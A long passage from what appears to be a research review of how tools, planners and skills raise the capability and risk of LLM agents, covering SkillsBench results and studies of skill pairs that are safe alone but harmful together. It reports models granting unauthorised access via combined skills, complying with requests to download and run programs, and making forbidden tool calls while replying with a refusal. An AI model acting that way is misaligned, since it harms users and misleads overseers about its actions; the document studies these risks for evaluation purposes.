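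The two versions also differed in training, so the experiment does not show what happens when an unchanged model receives a new tool. Training with the interpreter may have taught the model better ways to approach problems. On this point, the GPT-4 experiment is stronger evidence against the limit claim, which holds that one ceiling applies to all toolsets.

The model used the interpreter for more than arithmetic. In one problem, it had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon exists. It turned the geometry into an equation and wrote a program, which the interpreter ran to test all 10,000 pairs. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how well standard algorithms suited each problem. Even on the least suitable problems, the version with the interpreter was ahead of the version without it by about 9% after 256 attempts.

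They also propose, informally, that if each of several tools helps with some problems, there are larger tasks on which a model with all the tools does better than one using only text. This does not show that two tools can do more together than their separate effects would suggest, because the comparison is with a model that has no tools.

### Keeping facts in a database

An agent may need facts as well as a plan. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that memorises facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, with one that learns to query a database. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person's name, "birthplace" and a country.

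The number of facts a model can memorise is provably limited by its number of parameters. For example, a million unrelated facts, each with 1,024 possible values, contain ten million bits. If each parameter stores 16 bits, a model needs at least 625,000 parameters to hold them all, however good its training is. For a model with a database and a suitable retrieval tool, a fixed number of parameters is provably enough, no matter how many names the database contains, although the answers can only be as accurate as the database.

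In a talk on the work, Odonnat (2026) reports experiments with small models trained from scratch. For models without access to a database, the size needed to recall at least 95% of facts grew in proportion to the number of facts, but for models with access, it stopped growing beyond a certain number of facts. The models with access also began by memorising, and learned to write queries that worked on unfamiliar databases only when there were many facts to learn. Related facts took fewer parameters to memorise than independent ones, because knowing one fact helps to determine another.

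*T1* (2025) gives a similar proof for a tool that checks sums, which saves a small model from memorising a table of correct answers.

These results are about memory, so they do not show that a tool can replace planning, but they do matter for setting a ceiling. If a model fails at an attack only because it lacks one fact, such as a request format, a database with that fact could make the attack succeed without changing the model's planning score. An evaluator who blamed the failure on poor planning would have set the ceiling too low.

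### Following a supplied plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models the plan and the necessary knowledge, so that only execution could go wrong. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. It then received words from the dictionary, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. If "apple" stood for 12 and "river" for −30, the total would be 12 after "apple" and −18 after "river".

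Even a very reliable model can fail at a long task like this. If steps are independent and there are no retries, as in the earlier ten-action example, a model with accuracy *p* per step completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that a model has probability *s* of completing a task of about ln *s* / ln *p* steps.

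| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | About 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | About 693 steps |

Raising the accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length in the last column to about 138 steps. An agent could therefore complete much longer attacks without planning any better.

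In practice, accuracy fell as tasks went on. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and requiring an immediate answer. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its tasks. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would produce that result, but most of the models started closer to 100%, so they must have become less accurate along the way.

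To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of mistakes. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, which suggests that long contexts alone reduce accuracy. It fell further as the share of mistakes rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but mistakes still made them less accurate. Mistakes did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

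Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although all four models were given the plan, the best processed 18 times as many words as the worst. These are 2025 models, so the figures do not describe the current frontier.

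Differences in planning cannot explain that gap. The prediction claim could still hold, because models that execute plans reliably may also tend to plan well. A stricter test would compare models with equal planning scores but different execution scores. The results do show that a planning test requiring long written solutions can underestimate or overestimate a model's planning ability. Sinha and colleagues argue that some failures others have blamed on poor reasoning were failures of execution, since the models followed the right procedure for many steps before making a mistake.

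The task is artificial, as the paper acknowledges. Success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, and real agents can sometimes notice and undo their mistakes. A code interpreter would make the task easy, because a short program can look up and add thousands of numbers. Tools can therefore replace execution as well as planning, although the model must still call them correctly.

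### Discovering a tool without being told

In most experiments on tools, the prompt tells the model what each tool does. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies whether models discover useful tools by themselves. It breaks down the probability of success as *S* = *CRE* + *G*.

- *C* is the probability that the agent obtains the parts of a tool.
- *R* is the probability that it builds the tool once it has the parts.
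- *E* is the probability that it completes the task once it has built the tool.
- *G* is the probability that it completes the task without building the tool.

With invented values of 0.8 for *C*, 0.5 for *R*, 0.9 for *E* and 0.2 for *G*, the agent builds the tool and succeeds in 36% of attempts. It succeeds without the tool in another 20%, so *S* is 56%.

In the main game, an agent has to open about ten locked doors with a limited number of actions. It can search the doors repeatedly until it finds every key, or it can work out which two objects combine into a machine that supplies the keys. Larger models generally opened all the doors more often, but they did not always build the machine more often. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

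In a simpler experiment, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave models a long division problem and between 4 and 20 tools. One tool returned the answer and the others returned "no result". The tools had random letters as names and identical descriptions, so a model could find the useful one only by trying them. They tested one prompt that mentioned only that the tools existed and another that added that exactly one of them could solve the problem. The table shows the results for four sizes of Qwen3.5.

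| Parameters | Average tool calls, no hint | Found the useful tool, no hint | Found the useful tool, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 3.1 | 29% | 42% |
| 4 billion | 1.0 | 10% | 28% |
| 9 billion | 0.5 | 5% | 24% |
| 27 billion | 0.2 | 2% | 60% |

Ignoring the tools was often reasonable for these models. Without the hint, the largest model rarely tried a tool because it could usually do the division itself. It solved 157 of 180 problems without tools, while the smallest solved 35.

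Among the older Qwen3 models, the version with 8 billion parameters found the useful tool 93% of the time without the hint. The version with 32 billion found it only 6% of the time, even though it solved none of its 180 problems by hand. The hint raised the larger model's rate to 85%, so it was able to find the tool but usually didn't search for it without the hint. If the larger model is the better planner, the smaller model's lead is only weak evidence against the ranking claim, because it mostly reflects disposition rather than capability.

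Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues caution that they used only two environments and modest samples. They also turned off written reasoning in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models for the division task, and a model that could reason first might have used the tools better.

### How much planning it takes to call a planner

Someone who thinks the risk reduces to planning can reply that an external planner is useless to a model that doesn't know when to call it. Recognising that a task suits the planner is itself a planning decision, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4 could make it, since they sent every problem to the planner themselves.

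The reply is correct, but deciding to use the planner usually requires much less planning than the planner supplies. The solution to the blocks problem contains 12 actions, because the planner counts picking up a block and putting it down separately. With four possible actions at each step, there would be almost 17 million sequences of that length. Choosing a planner from a list of ten tools involves only ten options, and the tool's description may include instructions on when to use it. Real skills usually include such instructions. Written guidance like this can also help a model that has no planner.

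The experiments on tool discovery also suggest that a model's failure to call a tool can have little to do with its ability to plan. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the largest Qwen3.5 model's rate of finding the useful tool from 2% to 60%. Lin and Xu increased tool use through training. They rewarded their model for running code earlier, and its average number of code runs rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem on a set of competition problems, with no significant change in accuracy.

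Models can also differ greatly in how often they use a tool and still perform about equally well. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, each with a code interpreter. Both scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, and their scores on two other tests differed by one point or less. GPT-OSS used the interpreter on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax on 66.4%. The decision to call a tool may matter little when a model can solve most problems with or without it.

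The reply does help defend the prediction claim. An evaluator who knows that the toolset includes a planner can test several models with that planner and plot their success against their planning scores. The models still have to recognise suitable tasks and describe them correctly. If models that plan better also do this better, the planning score will predict success, although the curve with the planner may look very different from the curve without it.

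The claim that a model's planning capability limits the risk is harder to defend. In Barman, GPT-4 solved none of the 20 tasks alone and all 20 with the planner, so a limit based on what it could do alone would have been too low. Even a minimum planning score, below which models cannot use a planner at all, would depend on the toolset. GPT-4 with the planner solved nothing until it received a sample problem file, and anyone who publishes a planning skill can include one.

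For now, the domain file is probably a bigger obstacle to using a planner in an attack. Liu and colleagues had a human expert write theirs, listing every action with its preconditions and effects. An attacker usually doesn't have such a description of a victim's network, so an agent would have to discover many of the rules by trial and error before a planner could help. But evaluators can't treat this obstacle as an upper limit on the risk, because someone could later publish a domain file for a widely used system.

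## Adding skills to a fixed model

A planner does the planning for the model, but most skills only tell the model how to do a task. In a sample of 767,430 public skills that Li and colleagues downloaded, 59.9% consisted only of a file of instructions. Researchers measure what such guidance contributes by running the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, with and without the skills.

### How SkillsBench measures the effect of skills

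SkillsBench, the benchmark Li and colleagues built, applies this method to 87 tasks in eight fields, chosen from 400 proposals by 142 contributors. Most tasks would take a human specialist between one and four hours. Each task comes with its own data, a bundle of curated skills (ones that people selected and reviewed for the task) and a script that checks whether the result passes, so no language model marks the answers. The task instructions never mention the skills. The agent sees a short description of each skill and decides whether to open it.

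The experiment covered 18 configurations, each a particular model in a particular harness. Each configuration ran each task three times with the skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total. The average pass rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them. Every configuration improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, both in the OpenHands harness. The gains also varied by field.

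| Field | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
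| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data, which includes much more software engineering than hydrology, so skills add more knowledge in hydrology. One task was to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. With a skill that specified the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls for fitting it, 68.5% passed. The agents had lacked professional knowledge that better planning would probably not have supplied.

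Other skills do help with planning. In one task, the model must schedule factory work around machine maintenance. No run passed without skills, and 55.6% passed with a skill that explained how to formulate the problem for an optimisation solver. A program then did the searching, as with GPT-4 and its planner.

The average gain is weak evidence of how much skills help in everyday use, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also chose unusually high-quality skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

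People also disagree about how close the skills come to giving away the answers. Li and colleagues require each skill to serve a whole class of tasks, and an automated check rejects skills that contain a task's file names, constants or expected results. But *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the skills as tailored to the tasks. It cites a task about counting flood days whose three skills give the call for downloading water levels, the web address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting the days, which together are almost a solution. If that is right, the gains overstate how much an ordinary library of skills would help an ordinary user. The objection matters less for the limit claim, which also covers skills written for a specific attack.

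Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some of these, the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or led the agent to a solver it could not debug. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four runs out of 54, so chance could explain some of these losses.

### Whether scores without skills predict scores with them

SkillsBench does not score planning separately. The nearest substitute is a model's pass rate without skills, although that rate also depends on knowledge and execution. The table lists the fifteen models that ran in OpenHands, ordered by that rate.

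| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% | 47.2% | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% | 54.0% | 20.6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | 11.5 |
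| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5% | 44.7% | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 22.8% | 41.7% | 18.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

The rank correlation between the two pass rates is 0.82 across all 18 configurations and 0.74 within OpenHands. A value of 1 would mean the same order in both conditions, and 0 would mean no relation. These correlations, like the other calculations in this part, are based on the published results but do not appear in the paper.

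An OpenHands model's score without skills helps only modestly in predicting its pass rate with skills. When each of the fifteen models is left out in turn, a straight line fitted to the other fourteen misses the left-out model's pass rate with skills by about 6 points on average. Guessing the average pass rate of the other fourteen misses by about 8 points.

Much of the agreement comes from the models ranked highest and lowest. GPT-5.5 is first in both conditions, and MiniMax M2.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are the bottom two in both. Among the twelve models in between, the rank correlation is only 0.50. The pass rates are also averages over 87 bundles of skills, whereas the prediction claim is about each toolset separately. Predictions for a single bundle would probably be worse, because averaging evens out the peculiarities of individual tasks.

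### A reversal between two models

Of the 105 pairs of OpenHands models, 21 change order when the models receive skills. The clearest case is Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM 5.1. Flash leads 41.1% to 32.7% without skills, but GLM leads 58.4% to 48.2% with them. This reversal would refute the ranking claim if Flash were the better planner.

The 95% confidence intervals that Li and colleagues use are about ±6 points for each of these four pass rates. The two models are better compared using the interval for the difference between their pass rates, which on the same assumptions is 8.4 ± 8.2 points without skills and 10.2 ± 8.5 points with them. Both of these intervals barely exclude zero, although the models' individual intervals overlap in both conditions.

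These margins assume that all 261 runs in a condition are independent, but three attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. If each task counted as a single observation, the margins would grow to about 14 and 15 points, and neither difference would be clear. The wider margins are appropriate for a claim about tasks in general, although comparing the models task by task could narrow them. For a claim about only these 87 tasks, the original margins are, if anything, too wide.

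Flash and GLM are also the only one of the 21 reversed pairs for which the intervals around both differences exclude zero. Because this pair is the most striking of 105, chance is harder to rule out than it would be for a pair chosen in advance. The evidence that their gains differ is stronger (18.6 ± 11.9 points), but unequal gains alone do not refute the ranking claim.

Even if the reversal is real, it may have little to do with planning. Flash opened a skill in 55.9% of the runs that offered one, and GLM did so in 76.2%. How often a model opens skills depends partly on its tendency to use them, and the harness affects this. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened skills in 54.0% of its runs in OpenHands and 90.4% in Gemini CLI, Google's own harness, where it also passed more tasks with skills (60.8% against 52.8%). Li and colleagues tested Flash only in OpenHands, so it is unknown whether Flash would have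 improved in the same way. The difference in how often the models opened skills does not fully explain the reversal, because GLM also passed more of the runs in which it opened one (61.7% against 51.0% for Flash).

Flash might also have led without skills because it already knew more of the procedures that the skills describe. It would then have less to gain from them, whatever its planning ability. A proper test of the ranking claim would need to measure both models' planning ability separately from their performance with skills.

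The effect of the harness is a further difficulty for a score that describes the model alone. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1% of tasks in OpenHands and 43.0% in Claude Code. With skills, it passed 53.1% and 61.2%. The harness therefore made almost no difference until the agent had skills to use. (Other researchers have estimated how much of the variation in agents' scores comes from the model and how much from the harness.)

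### Setting a ceiling from results without skills

An evaluator could estimate a ceiling on the pass rate with skills by adding a safety margin to the pass rate without them. A margin of 25.7 points, the largest average gain of any configuration, would have been far too small for some individual tasks. The ten tasks that benefited most gained an average of 67.0 points. In one, which involves detecting intrusions into a computer network, none of the 54 runs without skills passed, while 81.5% of the runs with skills did.

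The pass rate on another task, about the cache of a language model, rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. The higher rate is 51 of 54 runs, so at least 17 of the 18 configurations passed at least once. With the right skill, weak models could do the task as well as strong ones. The models did not change, so neither did their planning capability. Any valid ceiling for the weaker models would therefore have to allow for success on this task.

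Li and colleagues attribute the improvement on the cache task partly to a ready-made script with suitable settings. A defender of the limit claim could exclude this script, like the published attack script, as planning done in advance. The flood skill would be harder to exclude for that reason, because much of what it supplied was the name of a statistical method.

### Skills that models write for themselves

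If a skill were only a plan written down, a capable model should be able to write its own. Li and colleagues tested this in three configurations. The model first studied the task and wrote skills for it without solving it. Then, in a separate session, the same model attempted the task with those skills instead of the curated ones.

| Configuration | Without skills | With its own skills | With curated skills |
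|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with their own skills than with no skills. Jiang and colleagues report that the loss was 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

The agents often ignored the skills they had written, so the result does not show that models are unable to write good ones. Li and colleagues examined twelve runs in Codex and Gemini CLI in detail, and in ten the agent never looked at the skills. Unread skills explain why there was no benefit, but not why the pass rate fell by 11 points. Missing runs could account for at most about 1 point of the fall in Codex and 3 in Gemini CLI. In Claude Code, where each run included both sessions, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that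 the task needed.

Some of the skills that agents did read contained confident mistakes. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the model wrote a skill warning that the coordinates were in millimetres. The agent converted them accordingly and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, whereas the curated skill said that no conversion was needed. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so even this mistake is debatable.)

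In the opposite case, a skill the model wrote itself succeeded where the curated one failed. The task was to fix a web page whose layout kept shifting, and the model had explored the test environment while writing the skill. The skill listed the faulty components and the order in which to fix them. Li and colleagues count this as leaked answers rather than reusable guidance. But it shows that a model can plan in one session and leave the plan for use in another.

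### Finding the right skill among thousands

A SkillsBench agent receives only curated skills that suit its task. Liu and colleagues made choosing skills progressively harder, using 84 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark and a collection of 34,198 public skills. In the easiest condition, they told the agent to load every curated skill. They then let the agent decide which skills to load, and after that added irrelevant skills to bring the total to five. In the hardest conditions, the agent had to search the whole collection for five skills, with the curated ones either included or removed.

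| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gain in points | Qwen3.5-397B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | – | 20.5% | – |
| Curated, with an instruction to load all | 55.4% | 20.0 | 41.2% | 20.7 |
| Curated, agent decides | 51.2% | 15.8 | 31.6% | 11.1 |
| Curated plus irrelevant skills | 43.5% | 8.1 | 33.7% | 13.2 |
| Search of a collection with the curated skills | 40.1% | 4.7 | 26.7% | 6.2 |
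| Search of a collection without them | 38.4% | 3.0 | 19.7% | −0.8 |

Kimi K2.5 gained 17.1 points from curated skills when it chose for itself which to use and 11.7 when it had to find them in the collection. It lost 2.0 points when the collection did not contain them. Each condition had 252 runs, so many of the differences between one condition and the next could be due to chance. If the runs are treated as independent, Opus fell by 7.7 ± 8.7 points when irrelevant skills were added to the curated ones. Its decline from the easiest condition to the hardest, 17.0 ± 8.6 points, is much less likely to be chance. The small losses for Kimi and Qwen in the last condition are well within the margin of error, so they only weakly support Liu and colleagues' suggestion that poor skills mislead weaker models.

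Opus often left useful skills unopened. It loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when only those were available, and in 31% when irrelevant ones were mixed in. Its searches also missed some curated skills, with the top five results including on average 65.5% of those for a task. Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is usually not what holds agents back. The two findings are compatible because agents in SkillsBench don't have to search a collection or sort through irrelevant skills.

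These results don't clearly show that planning limits what an agent gains from its toolset. Choosing a skill is a decision about how to reach a goal, but the strongest model did not choose best. When the agents had to find the curated skills themselves, Opus kept 30% of the gain it had made when the skills were supplied directly, Qwen kept 56% and Kimi kept 68%. Each model ran in a different harness, which Liu and colleagues think strongly influences how often an agent loads skills. When the curated skills were supplied, Kimi loaded at least one in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Opus.

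The risk from combining skills depends partly on who chooses them. An agent that selects poorly from a large library may never load the two skills that would be dangerous together, which offers some protection against accidents. But someone who wants the agent to cause harm can install exactly those two and tell it to load them. Evaluators who test only agents that search for their own skills would underestimate what such a person could achieve.

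Liu and colleagues also let models rewrite the skills they had found. The agent tried the task, without access to the test that would mark it, and then wrote new skills based on the attempt. When the collection included the curated skills, Opus's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2%. When it did not, the rate barely changed, going from 38.4% to 37.9%. The extra attempt therefore seems not to have been enough without relevant material to work from. With the curated skills included, the same procedure lowered Kimi's rate from 33.5% to 26.7%.

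### Varying the model, the harness and the skills separately

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment that would remove some of these ambiguities. It plans to run eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in each of four harnesses. Each combination will be tested without skills, with curated skills, and with a library of skills from which the model has to choose. Each condition will be run with and without memory of earlier successes, because remembered procedures could serve the same purpose as a skill. With four tasks and three attempts at each, the full design has 3,168 runs.

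Each task also has a list of permitted tools that stays the same in every harness. Researchers could therefore see whether adding a skill reverses the ranking of two models, and whether this happens in all four harnesses or only one. In SkillsBench, most models ran in a single harness.

Dong and colleagues describe the design in the November 2026 version of the paper but have not yet reported any results. They write that the evaluation is in progress.

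The results may also be hard to generalise, because there are only four tasks, two from materials science and two from biology. To estimate uncertainty, Dong and colleagues will repeatedly draw four tasks at random from these four, allowing repeats, but only 35 different selections are possible. They also intend to keep the text of the contributed skills private, so outsiders could not check how much of the planning was already written into a skill. Like SkillsBench, the experiment includes no separate planning test.

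### Bundles and single skills

In 64 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, the bundle contains two or more skills, and the agent is offered either all of them or none. The results therefore measure the gain from the whole bundle, not from each skill. In the flood-day task, for example, an agent that fails without the three skills and passes with them may have needed all three or only the web address.

Li and colleagues compare bundles of different sizes. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points on average, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Li and colleagues suggest that large bundles burden the agent or give conflicting advice. But they compared the bundle sizes across different tasks, and tasks that come with many skills may be harder to help with. They leave the question of when skills help or hinder one another to future work.

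Liu and colleagues describe one case that looks like a joint effect of two skills. The task was to split a neural network's calculations across several processors. The agent found two relevant skills but opened only one, which explained how to divide the network's weights but not how to pass the training signal between processors. Its program failed on more than one processor. After trying the task, the agent rewrote the skills into a single one that combined the first with a programming pattern from the second, and its new program passed every test. Combining the skills may not explain the improvement, because the agent had also gained experience of the task and had never attempted it with the second skill alone. To isolate the skills' joint effect, researchers would have to run the same model with neither skill, with each one separately and with both.

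## Pairs of individually safe skills

Two studies from 2026 tested pairs of skills that each pass a safety check alone. Their seemingly conflicting results can both be correct because the studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues measured whether models were willing to do something they could already do without the skills. Models agreed to a harmful request in 17 of 18 runs with no skills installed, but in only 11 of 18 with a risky pair. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that changed what the models could do. Harmful outcomes almost never occurred with only one skill of a pair, but with both skills one model produced them in over 90% of runs.

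### Counting risky pairs in a registry

Spera's theorem shows that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, but not how often real skills combine in this way. To measure this, Wang and colleagues built SkillReact and applied it to the ClawHub registry. They tried to download all 5,128 entries their crawler found but obtained only 1,520. They logged 286 of the roughly 3,600 failures and later traced most of the logged ones to faults in their own software. They cannot tell whether the unlogged failures had the same cause, so the 1,520 skills may not be typical of the registry.

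The scanner looks for eight capabilities, such as reading files, making outgoing network connections and starting other programs. It assigns a capability to a skill if the skill's code or written instructions contain an expression associated with that capability. It then checks the capabilities against ten forbidden combinations, such as file reading with outgoing network access.

1. The scanner flagged 869 of the 1,520 skills because each matched a forbidden combination alone. The other 651 passed.
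2. The 651 skills form 651 × 650 / 2, or 211,575, pairs.
3. The scanner pooled the capabilities of the two skills in each pair. In 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%, the pooled capabilities matched at least one forbidden combination.
4. Many of these pairs matched several combinations. Counting every match separately gives 78,878 hits.
5. A human auditor examined 200 hits, 20 for each combination, and upheld 39.
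6. Weighting each combination by its share of all hits gives an estimate that 18.2% of hits, or about 14,400, are real risks.

A typical flagged pair consists of an expense tracker that reads files and a productivity add-on that connects to the internet.

The weighted estimate depends heavily on a few judgements. The pair of file reading and outgoing network access accounts for 42.7% of all hits, and the auditor upheld only 2 of the 20 sampled for that pair. If the auditor had upheld two more, the overall estimate would have risen from 18.2% to about 22.5%. Wang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%.

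The 18.2% is a share of hits, and the share of pairs that are risky is harder to estimate. Every risky pair has at least one valid hit, so there cannot be more risky pairs than valid hits. On the point estimate, that limits risky pairs to at most 6.8% of the 211,575. If 18.2% of the flagged pairs were risky, there would be about 8,600 of them, or 4.05% of all pairs. The true figure could be lower, because several valid hits may come from the same pair. For example, a risky pair with access to passwords, files and the network matches at least three forbidden combinations, so it can produce three valid hits.

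### How reliable the audit is

The scanner's labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 50 of the skills independently, and its average agreement with the scanner was only 0.17 (Cohen's kappa). Agreement was 0.50 for outgoing network access but 0.03, barely above chance, for file reading. Yet 71.6% of the flagged pairs matched the combination of file reading and outgoing network access. The labels are noisy partly because the scanner reads documentation as well as code and ignores negation, so a phrase like "no API keys needed" can count as evidence of access to credentials.

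Without the network label, the scanner would have flagged under 2% of pairs. The raw figure of 22.25% therefore mostly reflects how often a skill that seems to use the network is paired with one that seems to read private data. Wang and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit on what their scanner can find and rely on the audit for their main result.

The audit removes many of the scanner's mistakes, but its only auditor saw the verdicts of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, before deciding on each hit. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 hits, calling 16 valid and 143 invalid, and the auditor upheld all of those verdicts. The models may have been right whenever they agreed, or the auditor may have tended to defer to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a second auditor who judges the hits before seeing the models' verdicts.

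The auditor decided independently only on the other 41 hits, and upheld 23 of them. The valid share of the sample would have been 8% if the auditor had rejected all 41 and 28.5% if the auditor had accepted them all.

A hit counted as valid if both capabilities were real and the harm was plausible in some workflow, even if nobody had shown that the skills worked together. The scanner doesn't check whether one skill's output can reach the other, which Li, Fu and colleagues require before they draw a link between two skills. It also assumes that both skills run in one session with no barrier between them, although some products isolate skills or ask the user to confirm each step.

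The audit sampled only flagged hits, so it could not find risks that the scanner had missed. The count also excludes groups of three skills and pairs in which one skill had already failed alone. The study supports the conclusion that a single registry probably contains thousands of pairs with a plausible route to harm that checking each skill separately would not reveal.

### Holding the request fixed and changing the skills

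Wang and colleagues then tested whether six models from other developers would act on such combinations. They gave each model the same three risky pairs of skills and the request that had divided the Claude models, which was to download and run a program. DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6 Plus each complied in all nine trials, Qwen3.6 Flash in eight, GLM 5.1 in three and Qwen3.7 Max in one.

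These trials all included a risky pair, so they don't show whether the pair made a difference. As a control, Wang and colleagues kept the request the same and varied only the skills. They ran each of the six models three times per condition.

| Skills in the prompt | Runs that complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| One skill of the risky pair | 12 |
| The other skill of the risky pair | 11 |
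| Two unrelated skills | 12 |
| The risky pair | 11 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed, and it was no higher with the risky pair than with two unrelated skills. Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine what an agent can reach, while whether it acts depends on the model.

The results support the part about the model. With the request and the skills held constant, compliance ranged from one of nine trials to all nine, so the range must come from differences between the models. The part about the skills rests on the scan and the definition of reachability, because the control could not have shown that a pair adds capability. The request named the harmful goal, no tools were running, and the models only had to write a reply, which they could do without any skills.

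The models in the Claude trials did run tools, but the skills gave them no new way to act there either, since every model already had a shell. Wang and colleagues also caution that the control did not include Haiku 4.5, the Claude model that always complied, and that Haiku's behaviour might depend more on the skills.

The drop from 17 runs to 11 is weak evidence that skills make models more cautious. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, according to a standard exact test that is not in the paper. But the 18 runs are three repeats for each of six models, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. If the drop is real, the danger of the pair probably didn't cause it, since two unrelated skills had almost the same effect.

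An agent's written replies are also an imperfect guide to its actions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six frontier models simulated tools in areas such as medicine and finance, along with requests for data that the models were not supposed to access. Every model sometimes refused in its final reply after making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised. An evaluator who read only the replies would have recorded all 219 cases as refusals.

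### When one skill supplies the target for another

Xie and colleagues ran tools in a simulated environment and recorded what changed. Their test of what they call capability flow has 150 cases, in areas such as access permissions, device control and scheduled tasks. Each case pairs a finding skill, which can only look things up, with an acting skill, which can change something. In an invented example, the finding skill might list the folders on a company server and the acting skill change who can open a folder. An agent with both could find the folder of salary records and give everyone access to it.

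A run counts as harmful only if the finding skill identifies a target and the acting skill makes a recorded change that affects that target. Describing the harmful action doesn't count, nor does using both skills for unrelated purposes.

The experiment had five conditions: a control, the finding skill alone, the acting skill alone, and both skills with each of two prompts. One prompt described an ordinary task without telling the agent to link the skills. The other told it to use both skills to find a target and act on it. Each of nine models attempted every case five times per condition, which gives 750 runs per model in each condition and 33,750 in all. No model caused the harm in the control or with the finding skill alone. The table shows how often each model caused it in the other three conditions.

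| Model | Acting skill alone | Both skills, ordinary task | Both skills, steps spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3% | 30.0% | 41.9% |
| GLM 5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 30.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | About 4% |
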